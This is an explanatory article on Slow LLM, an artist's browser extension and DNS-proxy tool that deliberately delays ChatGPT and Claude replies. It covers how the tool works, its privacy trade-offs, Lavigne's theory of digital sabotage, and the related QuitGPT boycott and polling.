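# Slow LLM, the browser extension that slows AI chatbots on purpose

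## What is Slow LLM?

Slow LLM is free software that makes AI chatbots seem to answer very slowly. The artist and programmer Sam Lavigne released it in March 2026, mainly as a browser extension. Users can still ask ChatGPT or Claude a question and read the whole answer, but the words take an irritatingly long time to appear. Lavigne thinks people have come to rely on chatbots for things they used to do themselves, and he built the delay to get in their way.

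LLM stands for large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that replies to text with text. People converse with these models through chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Slow LLM increases a chatbot's latency, the time a user waits for a response, which companies that sell chatbots normally try to keep short.

Slow LLM delays a chatbot's answer without changing it. The extension works at the user's end, where it intercepts the answer on its way to the screen and lets it through slowly. The model on the company's servers writes what it would have written anyway, so any errors or flattery remain. Most people learned of the project from 404 Media's interview, *This Web Tool Sabotages AI Chatbots By Making Them Really, Really Slow*, and a reader who knows only that headline might expect some damage to the chatbot itself. Lavigne describes the effect more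 carefully on the project's web page, *SLOW LLM*, writing that the extension makes LLMs "appear to run very slowly".

Lavigne is Assistant Professor of Synthetic Media and Algorithmic Justice at the Parsons School of Design in New York, part of The New School, according to his staff directory entry, *Sam Lavigne*. (Synthetic media are computer-generated text, images and sound; algorithmic justice concerns the fairness of decisions made by software.) He previously worked at the University of Texas at Austin. He has shown work at the Whitney Museum and the New Museum, among other places. Much of his work deals with surveillance, policing and automation, and much of it also consists of working software. On his site he lists, for instance, a script that automatically cuts videos into "supercuts", along with essays that include one on "digital sabotage", his term for interrupting the computer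 systems through which people work and live. Slow LLM is one of his experiments in such sabotage, prompted partly by his students.

### Versions and dates

The software comes in two forms. The extension slows two chatbots in a single browser. The other form, which Lavigne calls the "Enterprise Edition", works across a whole network and also slows Grok, from Elon Musk's AI company, and Google's Gemini.

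| Version | Chatbots it slows | Who feels it |
|---|---|---|
| Extension for Chrome | ChatGPT, Claude | Anyone using that browser |
| Extension for Firefox | ChatGPT, Claude | Anyone using that browser |
| "Enterprise Edition" | ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini | Everyone on the home, school or office network |

Lavigne gives away the "Enterprise Edition" of Slow LLM, though in business software the name usually means an expensive version for large companies. It relies on DNS, the system that turns a site's name into the numerical address of a server. Whoever controls the router changes one setting so that the network looks up addresses through Lavigne's server, and chatbots then become slow for everyone connected. Lavigne told 404 Media that using a random person's DNS is generally a bad idea for security reasons, and he recommends that people run their own server with the code he has published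 on GitHub.

Mozilla, the organisation behind Firefox, lists Lavigne's *SLOW LLM* (2026) in its add-on catalogue, with the same description and questions to the reader as the project page. The interview in 404 Media mentions only a Chrome extension, so people who learned of the project there may not know about the Firefox version. This omission matters when considering the number of users.

The earliest firm date in Mozilla's catalogue is 13 March 2026, when Lavigne last updated the Firefox version. It was still at version 1.0 in August. The extension is about 13 kilobytes and needs permission to access the user's data on chatgpt.com and claude.ai. Lavigne declares that it doesn't require any data collection. He has released it under the GNU General Public License, which allows anyone to copy and change the code as long as they pass it on under the same terms.

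Press coverage began about ten days later, on 23 March, when 404 Media published its interview. Other outlets reported the story within two days.

Lavigne then gave at least two public talks that spring. The first was an online event on Friday 17 April, held by Rhizome, a New York organisation for internet art, with the art app Artwrld. The announcement, Artwrld's *Sam Lavigne*, advertises a talk on his "humorous and subversive use of data" but does not mention Slow LLM, so there is little basis for calling it a launch event or a talk about the software. The second talk, which clearly did deal with Slow LLM, was "Self Sabotage: Slow Hot Computers and Slow LLMs", given on 14 May 2026 at AMRO (Art Meets Radical Openness), a festival in Linz, Austria. The programme entry, AMRO's *Self Sabotage*, lists it for seven to nine in the evening on "THU 14", without a month, but the festival's page on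 the artist, AMRO's *Sam Lavigne*, puts it in 2026, and the only Thursday the 14th in the first half of that year fell in May. The entry describes the subject as "slowness, friction, and intentional malfunction" used against computer systems that Lavigne regards as extractive, which is a wider target than chatbots.

### Three questions to the reader

The short project page reads like an advertisement for a medicine. Lavigne asks whether readers are worried that they, or people they love, might have one of three problems, then urges them to install the software the same day. The problems are quite different, and evidence that would settle one would do little to settle the others.

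Lavigne first asks about "participating in a massive de-skilling event". De-skilling means losing an ability because a tool now does the work. A translator who stops translating and only corrects a machine's drafts may find after some years that writing a fresh translation has become hard. Someone who never learned to translate has not lost anything, so researchers need to treat failure to acquire a skill as a separate effect. By using the words "massive" and "event", Lavigne describes de-skilling across a society rather than in one person, which is a much bigger claim and harder to test.

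The next item is "experiencing LLM-induced psychosis". Psychosis is a loss of touch with reality, typically through delusions (fixed false beliefs) or hallucinations. "LLM-induced psychosis", or "AI psychosis", is a popular name for cases in which such symptoms begin or get worse during heavy chatbot use. It is not a recognised diagnosis, and "induced" implies that the chatbot was the cause.

The last question is about "outsourcing cognitive and emotional functions to autocomplete". Lavigne mocks ChatGPT by calling it autocomplete, the phone keyboard feature that suggests the next word, but the comparison has a technical basis, since an LLM also composes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Unlike the other two questions, this one describes a habit without stating the harm. People routinely hand mental work to calculators and calendars, and most are not harmed by it. The page gives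 no argument that handing over an essay, or a quarrel with a partner, is different.

Lavigne presents all of this as questions rather than claims. He promises only that the software will slow chatbots down, and leaves readers to infer that this might restore a skill or calm a delusion. The project is partly a joke (Mozilla's catalogue lists it under "Games & Entertainment"), but in the interview he repeats two of the three worries seriously.

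Lavigne invites people to install Slow LLM on the computer of a "loved one," and his short pitch doesn't suggest asking that person first. 404 Media noted that someone could turn the software on without anyone noticing, because most users would blame the delay on technical trouble at OpenAI or Google. Lavigne told the site that he had not yet tried it on "unwitting subjects" but was thinking about it.

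### Lavigne's reasons

When he explained his motives to 404 Media, he talked mostly about lost skills. He had seen how far some of his students and acquaintances relied on chatbots for basic tasks, and he believed they were forgetting things they had once learned to do. He expects this loss to become more extreme as people rely more on LLMs. He does not mention psychosis in any of the remarks the site quotes. The article's opening does mention people outsourcing their "sanity", but those are the reporter's words. Describing Slow LLM as a response to AI psychosis would therefore be a mistake, though the project page might easily give visitors that idea.

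Lavigne's central idea is friction, the effort or delay between a person and what they want to do. Software designers usually treat friction as a defect and reduce it by saving clicks and shortening waits. Lavigne thinks chatbots have taken this too far by presenting every difficulty as something to hand over to a machine, including the difficulties through which people learn. His remedy was to "add some friction back in". He said that anything that takes the friction out of a difficult task "makes you not learn, and it removes the learning you've already achieved".

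That sentence contains two claims. The claim about not learning is more modest, and many teachers would probably accept some version of it, because a student who hasn't done an exercise hasn't had the practice. The stronger claim, that existing knowledge disappears, needs evidence that follows the same people over time, but Lavigne offers only what he noticed among people he knows. He is well placed to notice because he teaches studio courses, but he has no comparison group and can't tell a student who has forgotten how to do something from one who can't be bothered. There is also a gap in the reasoning, because the friction that teaches is the effort of working on the problem, while Slow LLM adds the boredom of waiting for someone else's answer. Waiting might push people back to the work, but they might also just wait or open another tool.

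Lavigne told 404 Media that he used Claude to write some of the code for Slow LLM, until the code began to work and slowed Claude down, leaving him to finish by himself. He was able to do so, so he was hardly the sort of user he worries about. He hopes people will think a little more about how they use chatbots, though he isn't asking everyone to give them up. He also wants people to consider ways of interrupting the "flows of data" and "flows of power" that run through so much of daily life.

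These aims call for different measures of success. If Slow LLM is meant to treat dependence, it matters how many people install it, how long they keep it and what they do instead. If it is meant to provoke thought, it may fully achieve Lavigne's aim even with someone who reads about it and never installs it.

### Users and press coverage

On the first measure, the known figures are very small. In August 2026, when Mozilla's page for the extension was about five months old, it showed 3 users and no reviews. That count excludes Chrome users, so it doesn't represent total use. Most of the press articles name Chrome as the browser, but none says how many people use the extension there. Lavigne said in March that he had not heard from anyone who had got the Enterprise Edition running at a workplace or a school. That was early, and people who had secretly slowed their employer's network would have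 had good reason to keep quiet about it. Still, nothing points to wide use. For comparison, Reid (2026), in *An artist built a tool that makes ChatGPT run painfully slow*, puts the number of people who have taken up chatbots at hundreds of millions.

Slow LLM's press coverage was much larger than its known use, but it contained less original reporting than the number of articles suggests, because much of it draws on one interview. Reid's article, on the website of the car and technology brand Supercar Blondie, takes its quotations from 404 Media and the project page. So does *Chrome Extension Developed to Slow Down Chatbot Responses* (2026), published on 24 March by the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog, which gets details wrong. Lavigne had joked that people faced with a slow chatbot might "rage-quit LLMs". In ForkLog's version, he imagines them dropping out of graduate school in anger, perhaps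 because LLM is also the abbreviation for a law degree. The article also mistakes the name of Tega Brain, an artist who often works with Lavigne, for a pseudonym.

In Tom's Guide's *Not ready to QuitGPT?*, Amanda Caswell writes that she installed the extension, found it extremely frustrating and removed it. She discusses it alongside QuitGPT, a campaign to give up ChatGPT altogether, and takes both as signs that some users have begun to question how much they rely on AI. According to the line under the headline, "people are actually using it", but Caswell is the only user in the article, and she doubts that Slow LLM will ever go mainstream.

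## How does it make a chatbot slow?

In Caswell's account for Tom's Guide, Slow LLM drew out her chatbot's replies by more than a few seconds but didn't stop them. The extension can do this because a chatbot's answer reaches the browser in small pieces, and a program inside the browser can hold each piece for a while before it appears on the screen.

### A question without the extension

When a user types a question into ChatGPT and presses Enter, the web page runs code written in JavaScript, the language that browsers run. The code sends the question to a server by calling fetch, a standard browser function that sends requests and collects the replies.

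On the company's server, an LLM produces text one fragment at a time, typically a short word or part of a longer one, and each fragment depends on those before it. The server streams the answer, sending each bit of text more or less as the model produces it, so that users don't stare at an empty screen until the whole answer is ready.

Streaming also makes the wait look natural. In *chat speed*, the writer Sloan observes that an LLM is astonishingly fast compared with a person typing, but "glacial" compared with any other computer program. The chat format invites the comparison with a person, which gives companies a "cover story" for showing the words gradually. Slow LLM benefits from the same cover story, because a slowed chatbot still looks as if it is typing.

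In the browser, fetch gives the page a reply as soon as its opening lines arrive, before the rest has come in. *Response*, an entry in MDN's reference work for web developers, describes the reply's body as a stream. The page reads a piece from the stream, displays the words in it and repeats this until the stream closes. These pieces needn't match the model's fragments, since the server or the network may combine several fragments into one piece.

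### The same question with the extension

Slow LLM replaces the browser's fetch function with Lavigne's own version, which delays the pieces of the chatbot's reply. Neither his project page nor the press coverage gives the rule that sets the length of the delay, so the steps below describe the general method for a patch of this kind, and Slow LLM may differ in its details.

1. Before the chatbot's own program starts, the extension saves the original fetch under another name and puts its replacement where the original was.
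2. The user sends a question. The page calls fetch as usual and so runs the replacement.
3. The replacement calls the original, which sends the question to the server immediately and unaltered.
4. When the reply begins to arrive, the replacement checks whether it is a chatbot's answer. It can let other data, such as the user's settings, straight through.
5. If it is an answer, the replacement copies the pieces into a second stream, pausing between one piece and the next.
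6. The page receives the second stream and displays it as though it had come directly from the server.

Most of this is ordinary web programming. MDN's *Streams API concepts* explains that a page can use the ready-made stream from a fetch request or build its own. MDN's sample code does both, copying an image piece by piece from a fetch stream into a custom one. Adding a timer to the copying loop would delay the image without changing it.

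If the code collected pieces only at intervals, the browser might combine everything that had arrived in the meantime into one large piece. The answer would then appear in bursts but finish hardly later than usual. A more reliable patch collects the pieces promptly, keeps them in a queue and releases them on a timer.

JavaScript allows the replacement because "fetch" is only a name that points to the browser's built-in function. A script can point the name at another function, and any code on that page that looks up fetch afterwards will run the substitute. 404 Media calls this a "quirk" of the language, but programmers have long relied on it. When fetch was new, many websites supplied their own version for visitors whose browsers lacked it.

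Chrome and Firefox normally run an extension's scripts in a separate compartment with its own list of names, so the extension has to put its replacement for fetch in the page's compartment. It also has to do this early, because if the chatbot's program has already saved a copy of the original fetch, the program can keep using that copy instead of the replacement.

Other extensions use similar interception to speed chatbots up. *AI Chat Turbo*, made by schroeder.dev for ChatGPT and Claude, catches the conversation data before the page displays it and removes the older messages, so that long chats load and scroll faster. The model still works from the full conversation. Both extensions change what happens on the user's screen without affecting how the model works.

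The model runs at normal speed because the delay happens after the answer has left the company's server. WHATWG, the group that maintains many of the web's technical standards, notes in its standard for streams that the flow of data over a network connection can be controlled by changing how much the receiver will accept at a time. A browser that stopped accepting data would therefore eventually make the server pause. But a few paragraphs of text amount to very little data, and the user's computer normally has room for all of it. The server can send the whole answer without waiting, so Slow LLM doesn't change how much computing the company does.

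### A worked example

An answer that arrives in 100 pieces, one every 0.05 seconds, would normally take 5 seconds. (These numbers are illustrative, not Lavigne's settings.) The replacement shows the first piece on arrival and each later piece 0.3 seconds after the one before it. The hundredth piece appears after 0.05 + 99 × 0.3 = 29.75 seconds, so the answer takes about 30 seconds.

| Seconds since the answer began | Pieces that have reached the browser | Pieces on the screen |
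|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 4 |
| 5 | 100 | 17 |
| 15 | 100 | 50 |
| 30 | 100 | 100 |

After 5 seconds the model has finished, but the user can read only 17 pieces, and the other 83 are still in the browser's memory. Pressing the stop button then would not save the company's server any work. ChatGPT and Claude normally save conversations on their servers, so reloading the page might show the complete answer, unless the patch also slows the loading of saved conversations.

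Under this rule, the total time is roughly the number of pieces multiplied by the gap, so long answers are delayed the most. With a gap of 0.3 seconds, an answer of 1,000 pieces would take about five minutes. A gap shorter than the normal spacing, say 0.03 seconds, would have no effect because the pieces would already arrive further apart than that. The delay also depends on the size of the pieces. If the server sent the same 5-second answer as 20 larger pieces, a 0.3-second gap would stretch it only to about 6 seconds. To make the text appear slowly and steadily, a programmer would have to split those pieces up again.

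A single pause at the start would feel quite different. Web developers use such pauses to test how their sites cope with slow servers, and the Chrome Web Store listing for one of their tools, *Throttlade*, suggests a rule that delays certain replies by 1,500 milliseconds. In the example, that rule would bring the total to 6.5 seconds, and the words would flow at their usual speed once they began. 404 Media describes Slow LLM as stretching the response over a very long period, which fits repeated small delays much better than one pause.

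### What the extension is able to read

Code that can delay an answer can also read it. Mozilla's catalogue lists a permission for *SLOW LLM* of the kind Firefox announces when an extension needs access to particular websites, as Mozilla's *Requesting the right permissions* explains to developers. Mozilla's *Permission request messages for Firefox extensions*, written for ordinary users, warns that such an extension could read the content of pages on those sites, which on a chatbot's site includes the conversation.

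In the Mozilla bug report *Extension permission help page should expand "Access all data" definition*, dveditz pointed out that these scripts can also reach cookies, the small files that keep a user logged in, and can request data from the server that doesn't appear on the page. A malicious extension with Slow LLM's permissions might therefore be able to collect conversations that the user hadn't opened for months.

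Nothing suggests that Slow LLM does any of this. Mozilla does, however, present Lavigne's declaration about data collection as the developer's statement and not as its own finding. The better assurance is that people can check. An extension's JavaScript is readable text once someone unpacks the file, and at 13 kilobytes a competent programmer could get through this one in a sitting. The licence also lets them change the code, for instance to shorten the delay. (Lavigne chose version 3 of the GNU licence "only", so nobody may substitute the terms of a later version.)

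### The network version

The "Enterprise Edition" slows the connection between the network and the chatbot, without changing the browser. A laptop that looks up chatgpt.com would normally receive the site's real address. For chatbot domains, Lavigne's DNS server instead returns the address of a proxy, a server that passes traffic between the user and the site.

The laptop then connects to the proxy, which connects to the real chatbot. The question and the answer both travel through the proxy, which throttles the traffic, or limits its speed. For every other name, Lavigne's server forwards the lookup to Google's public DNS and returns the address Google supplies, according to his project page, *SLOW LLM*. The laptop can therefore connect directly to a newspaper's or a bank's site.

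Throttling proxies are an old tool. Willison (2009), in *13th January 2009*, recommended Sloppy, a proxy that imitated a slow connection to a chosen site so that developers could test their pages. Lavigne added the use of DNS to direct people to the proxy without touching their computers.

Lavigne's proxy adds its delay after the address lookup, so it can slow every answer. *SlowDNS, a deliberately slow DNS proxy*, by spencer-p, describes software that delays the lookup itself, waiting 30 seconds before returning a site's address. The programmer wanted to cure the habit of seeking instant gratification online. Once the address arrives, the site runs at full speed, and since computers remember addresses for a while, the next visit may involve no wait. That would discourage someone from opening a chatbot on impulse but would do little to slow a conversation already under way.

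The proxy is less selective than the extension, however. If the data remains encrypted, the proxy can't distinguish the answer from everything else the chatbot's site sends. Suppose the 100 pieces in the example total 10,000 bytes. To stretch them over 30 seconds, the proxy would have to limit the flow to about 333 bytes a second. If it applied the same limit to everything, a picture of one million bytes would take 50 minutes. Lavigne may use a gentler limit or a cleverer rule, but he doesn't describe either on the project page.

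### What the operator of the server can see

Chatbots, like nearly all websites, encrypt the traffic between the user's device and their servers. To read that traffic, a proxy would have to pose as ChatGPT, using a certificate (a digital proof of identity) that the user's device accepted. An employer can install such a certificate on computers it manages, but changing a router's DNS setting doesn't install one. Lavigne's method requires only that DNS change, so his proxy most likely passes the encrypted data along without reading it.

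In that case the operator of the proxy can't read the questions, the answers or the user's password. The operator can still see the internet address of the home or office, which chatbot someone there is using, when they use it and how much data goes each way. The sizes of the encrypted pieces might reveal a little more, since short words tend to make small pieces, although companies can pad the pieces to hide the difference.

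The DNS server reveals less about each visit but covers far more of them. Its operator can see the name of every site that devices on the network look up through it, including sites unrelated to chatbots. The names alone might show that someone in the house has been visiting a clinic, a divorce lawyer or a dating site, though not which pages they opened or what they wrote. The lookups normally come from the router, so the operator would see them as coming from one household and would have to guess which person made them. Google also receives the forwarded lookups, but from Lavigne's server rather than directly from the household. Lavigne doesn't say on the project page whether his server keeps a record.

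A dishonest operator could do worse by returning false addresses. Someone who typed the name of a bank might land on a copy of its site. Encryption is a strong defence, because the copy wouldn't have the bank's certificate and the browser would show a warning. But people click past warnings, and some older sites and household gadgets don't encrypt their traffic. The warnings can also be hard to interpret. According to jstoneky's listing for *DNS Medic*, an extension that diagnoses such problems, even harmless blocking by a DNS server can appear in the browser as a certificate error.

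Even if the operator is honest, an intruder who took over the server would gain the same powers. If the server stopped working, most websites would become unreachable for everyone who depended on it.

These are good reasons for Lavigne's advice to run one's own server. Caswell repeats it and adds that routing traffic through third-party DNS tools always carries some risk. An ordinary DNS server handles only lookups, not the user's traffic, but with Slow LLM the chatbot traffic does go through a machine that somebody else controls. Running both the DNS server and the proxy at home means that no stranger controls them, though whoever runs the server can still see which sites the rest of the family visit.

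### What Slow LLM doesn't slow

The extension works only in the browser where it is installed, and only on the two sites it has permission to access. A user who gets tired of waiting can open Gemini, switch to another browser or pick up a phone. The extension can't slow the separate ChatGPT and Claude apps, even on the same computer. In Firefox, opening a private window may also avoid the delay, because extensions run there only if the user allows it. Mozilla's *About permission request messages for Firefox extensions* mentions a checkbox for this at installation.

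Lavigne's network version prevents most of these workarounds. It affects apps as well as browsers, because both have to look up the chatbot's address. But it doesn't affect a phone that switches from Wi-Fi to the mobile network, or a laptop using a VPN, which sends its traffic through an encrypted connection to another network. Some browsers can also use their own DNS service instead of the one the router chooses. A list of chatbot names also can't deal with AI built into other products. If a search engine delivers its AI summary from the same address as its ordinary results, Lavigne's method can't slow one without slowing the other.

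The companies could also disable the extension without meaning to. The patch works only if the chatbot's page uses fetch to receive answers, but browsers can receive data in other ways, such as through WebSockets, which keep a connection open for messages in both directions. If OpenAI switched ChatGPT's answers to one of these, the replacement function would have nothing to delay and the chatbot would return to full speed. A smaller change might make the page reject the copied stream and show an error.

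ChatGPT's page has changed since Lavigne last updated the Firefox version in March. The software vendor AI Toolbox reports in a troubleshooting guide that the page has loaded long conversations in smaller sections since 21 August 2026. This affects how old messages load, not how new ones stream, so it may well not have affected Slow LLM. AI Toolbox also repeats OpenAI's advice to test a slow chatbot with extensions switched off. That test would quickly identify the Slow LLM extension as the cause, but it would not affect the version that runs on the network.

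Lavigne's idea also depends on the user waiting for replies, which people who give work to AI agents often don't do. An agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a many-step task with little supervision. AI Productivity, a site about AI tools, describes how the programmer Parsons had Claude spend six hours on a debugging problem, roughly double his estimate for doing it by hand. He still benefited because he worked on other things meanwhile. If the job had involved 200 exchanges with the model and each had taken 25 seconds longer, it would have finished about 83 minutes later, and he might not have noticed. Such agents often run outside the browser and connect to the model through an address meant for software developers, so the extension wouldn't affect them. The network version would affect them only if its list included that address.

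## Why build software that hinders its user?

Slow LLM is easy to get round, but Lavigne did not make it to lock people out of chatbots. By 2026 he had been writing programs that hinder their own users for ten years, and he had explained why in *Gaslighting Your Boss*, a 2021 essay for the New York arts centre Pioneer Works. He starts with the tricks that workers played on their employers a century ago and asks what they would look like on a laptop.

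### Flynn's definition of sabotage

Lavigne takes his definition from Elizabeth Gurley Flynn, an American labour organiser who wrote a pamphlet for the Industrial Workers of the World (IWW), a radical union. Flynn (1917), in *Sabotage*, defines sabotage as "the withdrawal of efficiency". Workers who practise it stay in their jobs but do less, or do it worse, until the employer has lost enough money to give way. (According to the union's archive, the IWW first published Flynn's pamphlet in October 1916 and later withdrew it from its official literature.)

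Flynn describes workers who reduce the quantity or quality of their work, or the service customers receive. After losing a strike in 1889, Scottish dockers went back to work and handled cargo as slowly and clumsily as the strike-breakers had. Within months, she writes, they had won everything they had struck for. Milk drivers could add enough water to milk their employer had already watered down to make customers send it back. A waiter could truthfully tell a customer that the lobster salad was rotten. French railway staff once followed their rule book exactly, inspecting every bolt on the engine while passengers waited, and threw the railways into chaos within three days. Flynn was writing propaganda, and the workers in her stories nearly always win, so the stories are better evidence of what she meant by sabotage than of how often it worked.

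All these methods target the employer's profit. Lavigne likewise suggests thinking of sabotage as interfering with profit for political ends. He also sees it as a kind of education, because workers have to find out where profit comes from before they can damage it, and he expects them to discover that it comes from their own work. Workers could therefore learn from a slowdown even if it cost the employer very little.

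### When the workplace is also home

Flynn's weavers left the loom at the mill when their shift ended, so putting vinegar on it to stop it running harmed only the mill. Lavigne points out that many people now do their paid work on the same laptop or phone they use to see friends, talk to their families and find partners. He includes gig workers, such as delivery riders, who receive their jobs through their own phones. Anyone who makes such a device run badly to spite an employer will also have trouble sending a message home, so Lavigne concludes that digital sabotage "might also be an act of self-sabotage".

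Lavigne recommends hindering the user. He argues that the "self" that suffers is one that technology companies have made. On their platforms, a person exists as data for companies to buy and sell, and learns to put individual expression above everything else. He thinks people should obstruct that self whenever they can. He also calls the phone a "choke point" because it makes money for somebody else and its owner can interrupt that.

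This is the weakest step in the essay. Someone whose laptop freezes may miss a call from their mother, which is a loss to them whatever one thinks of the platform that carried the call. Lavigne lists family and romance among the things that might suffer, but he doesn't explain how to hinder only the part of a life that belongs to the companies, since a slow computer also slows the rest.

### Lavigne's earlier works

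Lavigne had put the idea into practice with *Slow Hot Computer* (2016), a website that slows and heats the visitor's computer. According to Radical Openness' *Slow Hot Computer*, a text for an exhibition during the Linz festival where he spoke in 2026, the site repeatedly downloads an image file until the computer almost stops. The computer remains just usable, so an employee can claim to be working. The site puts real strain on the computer, whereas Slow LLM only holds back an answer that has already arrived.

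*The Good Life* (2017), by Lavigne and the artist Tega Brain, sends subscribers 225,000 emails written by employees of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal in 2001. The messages fill subscribers' inboxes with old office quarrels and reminders of past meetings, and interfere with their spam filters.

Lavigne made two works about video meetings in 2021, when many office workers were at home because of the pandemic. *Zoom Deleter* constantly checks a computer for the meeting program Zoom and deletes it whenever it appears. People had downloaded it 2,289 times by the time he wrote the essay. *Zoom Escaper* instead spoils the user's audio with an echo, a bad connection, or the sound of building work or a man weeping, which should make the other people in the meeting want the user to leave.

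*Perfect Sleep*, which he made with Brain in the same year, is an alarm app that lets its user sleep a little longer every day. If it added five minutes a day, for example, an alarm set for seven in the morning would ring at noon after two months. Brain explains the app's purpose in a published conversation, *Sabotage, Implementation, and Expanded Geo-engineering* (Brain, Kirsch and colleagues, 2025). She argues that economic output still comes with carbon emissions, so people who rest more and produce less might lower both. She credits Lavigne with the interest in self-sabotage as a "potential lever".

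In *Cold Call* (2023), the pair also tried to waste oil and gas executives' time by asking audience members to phone them and keep them talking. This is closer to Flynn's sabotage, because the industry bears the loss and the caller gives up only a few minutes.

Lavigne says he tried to make his own programs as easy to use as possible. This is part of the joke, but it is also practical, because a difficult installation would put off people who wanted the obstacle. He did the same with Slow LLM, which takes a few clicks to add to a browser.

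### From the boss's profit to the user's habits

*Zoom Escaper* is fairly clearly for people who want to get out of a meeting that somebody else has called, whereas people often open ChatGPT by choice. Lavigne's project page, *SLOW LLM*, mentions businesses only as places to install the network version, and its questions are all about what users may be doing to their own minds. His target has therefore moved from people's work for an employer towards the way they think.

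The purpose of the hindrance has also changed. *Slow Hot Computer* made people less productive, which Lavigne considered a gain. Slow LLM reduces its users' output somewhat too, but it is meant to leave them more capable by keeping up skills they would otherwise leave to a chatbot.

Slow LLM may even work against the sort of worker Flynn had in mind. Her dockers wanted to do less work for their pay. An office worker who has Claude write a report in ten minutes and idles for the rest of the morning also does less for the same pay. A colleague who installs Slow LLM and writes the report without Claude does more work for the same wage, and the employer loses only if the report is late or worse.

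Flynn's pamphlet contains a closer precedent. During a strike in New York, hotel workers told her about soup cauldrons that nobody had cleaned for months. She argued that a worker who threw in half a pound of salt would be doing the diners a favour, since inedible soup was better for them than soup that slowly poisoned them. Lavigne similarly spoils a product that he considers bad for its users. The comparison holds only if chatbots harm their users, since otherwise Slow LLM just makes a harmless product worse. Judging that requires evidence about skills and mental health, which his essay doesn't discuss.

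### Other ways of refusing AI

Brain has made her own browser tool to counter the effects of AI. It limits web searches to results from before 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, according to 404 Media's *'Slop Evader' Lets You Surf the Web Like It’s 2022*. ("Slop" is a common name for low-quality material made with AI.) Because the tool filters by date, it also removes everything people have written themselves since then, including four years of news. A reviewer at Fast Company called it "50% brilliant, 50% useless" and wanted browsers to have a built-in switch to turn off machine-made content.

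Slop Evader and Slow LLM treat effort in opposite ways, though they look like companion pieces. In Slop Evader's entry in the Chrome catalogue, Brain complains that searching has become more tiring because people now have to question whether everything they see is real. She offers them a rest from that work. With Slow LLM, Lavigne wants to give people more work because he thinks they need it.

The QuitGPT boycott is far larger than either project. Its organisers described it in *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview with Psst.org, a nonprofit that helps technology workers disclose information in the public interest. They started the boycott after OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave millions of dollars to MAGA Inc., a political fund that supports President Trump. Futurism puts the gift at $25 million and adds a second grievance, that the US immigration enforcement agency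 ICE uses a ChatGPT-powered tool to recruit staff.

The QuitGPT boycott grew quickly at the end of February 2026. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted access to its AI, and within hours OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for classified military networks (Farrant, 2026, *'Cancel ChatGPT'*). Its organisers want OpenAI's executives to stop donating to Trump and to the technology industry's political funds. They also want the company to refuse to let its AI be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human control. They say they will end the boycott only after verification that OpenAI has met these demands.

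Nobody outside the campaign has established how many people have joined. QuitGPT claimed 1.5 million people in early March and four million by June, and its organisers said 4.5 million in the interview. These totals include people who signed up on the website or shared a post. A commenter on the forum post *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT* noticed that visitors to the site could tick several boxes, only one of which said they had cancelled a subscription. The organisers estimate that they caused more than 200,000 cancellations, a figure Psst.org hasn't verified. The interview's introduction credits QuitGPT with getting over four million people to cancel, about twenty times as many.

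ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users around the time of the Pentagon deal, according to FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*. Four and a half million supporters would be about 0.5% of them. If each of the 200,000 cancelled subscriptions cost $20 a month, OpenAI would lose about $4 million a month. The organisers also claim to have reduced OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion, but that is hard to check because its shares were not yet publicly traded that spring.

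People can join QuitGPT without using AI any less. The campaign recommends other chatbots, including Claude and Gemini, and its organisers say they are "not an anti-AI movement". Yet on their website, as quoted by Futurism, they also blame ChatGPT for mental-health crises and for encouraging dependence. Moving to Claude would punish OpenAI, but someone who depended on ChatGPT might come to depend on Claude instead. Lavigne slows Claude too, because for his purposes it doesn't matter much which company the user relies on.

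The two projects also require different kinds of effort. In The Guardian's *Quit ChatGPT*, the historian Rutger Bregman argues that the great boycotts succeeded because they needed only a small, easy act from enough ordinary people, such as buying a different coffee or beer. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* casts some doubt on the comparison, because people have built ChatGPT into their jobs and private lives and leaving it is a real inconvenience. Inconvenience is the whole point of Lavigne's Slow LLM. If Bregman is right about why boycotts spread, Slow LLM is unlikely to become one.

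Other campaigners have turned to elections and walkouts. By September 2026 QuitGPT's organisers were also running *Bleeding the Future*, a campaign for politicians to refuse money from Leading the Future, a fund that Brockman and other technology investors back. More than 50 organisations have joined, and the signatories include Senator Edward Markey. Irreplaceable called on Americans to walk out on 20 October in its *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, and its partners included the union National Nurses United. The walkout is the closest of all these efforts to the labour movement Flynn belonged to, because its organisers asked people to act together on the same day.

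### What the polls show

These campaigners have plenty of potential support. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 American adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. In late September, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said too quickly.

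But the question was about how fast the technology is developing, and someone who answers "too fast" may still want a quick reply from ChatGPT. Use has risen even as people worry. In NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share of Americans who never use AI in their personal lives fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% that November. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), roughly one in four adults now use chatbots every day, although more adults expect AI to affect them badly than well. One in ten use chatbots for emotional support, a minority that still amounts to many people and includes the sort of user Lavigne has in mind when he talks about outsourced feelings.

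### Can one person's slowdown matter?

Lavigne himself raises the most obvious objection to his work. In *Gaslighting Your Boss*, he grants that a business can treat individual slowdowns as part of its costs, reprimand or fire the worker, and continue as before. Only collective action is hard to absorb. Slow LLM has very few known users, and even *Zoom Deleter*, with 2,289 downloads, had far too few for Zoom or an employer to notice.

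It also isn't clear that more Slow LLM users would hurt the companies. An irritated subscriber who asks fewer questions but keeps paying a flat monthly fee saves OpenAI money, so the extension would cost the company much only if it annoyed people into cancelling. The forum commenter saw a similar problem with boycotting the free version of ChatGPT, since OpenAI would have fewer answers to pay for, though its investors might lose confidence.

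Lavigne replies that he cares more about what people notice than about how much output they withhold. He would like people to use his tools together "when and if needed", but he hopes above all that the tools will show them who profits from their devices. In the conversation with Brain, he also calls individual action a "wildly insufficient" way of looking at climate change. Brain describes their projects as extremely small-scale working examples that she hopes will remind people that they can act.

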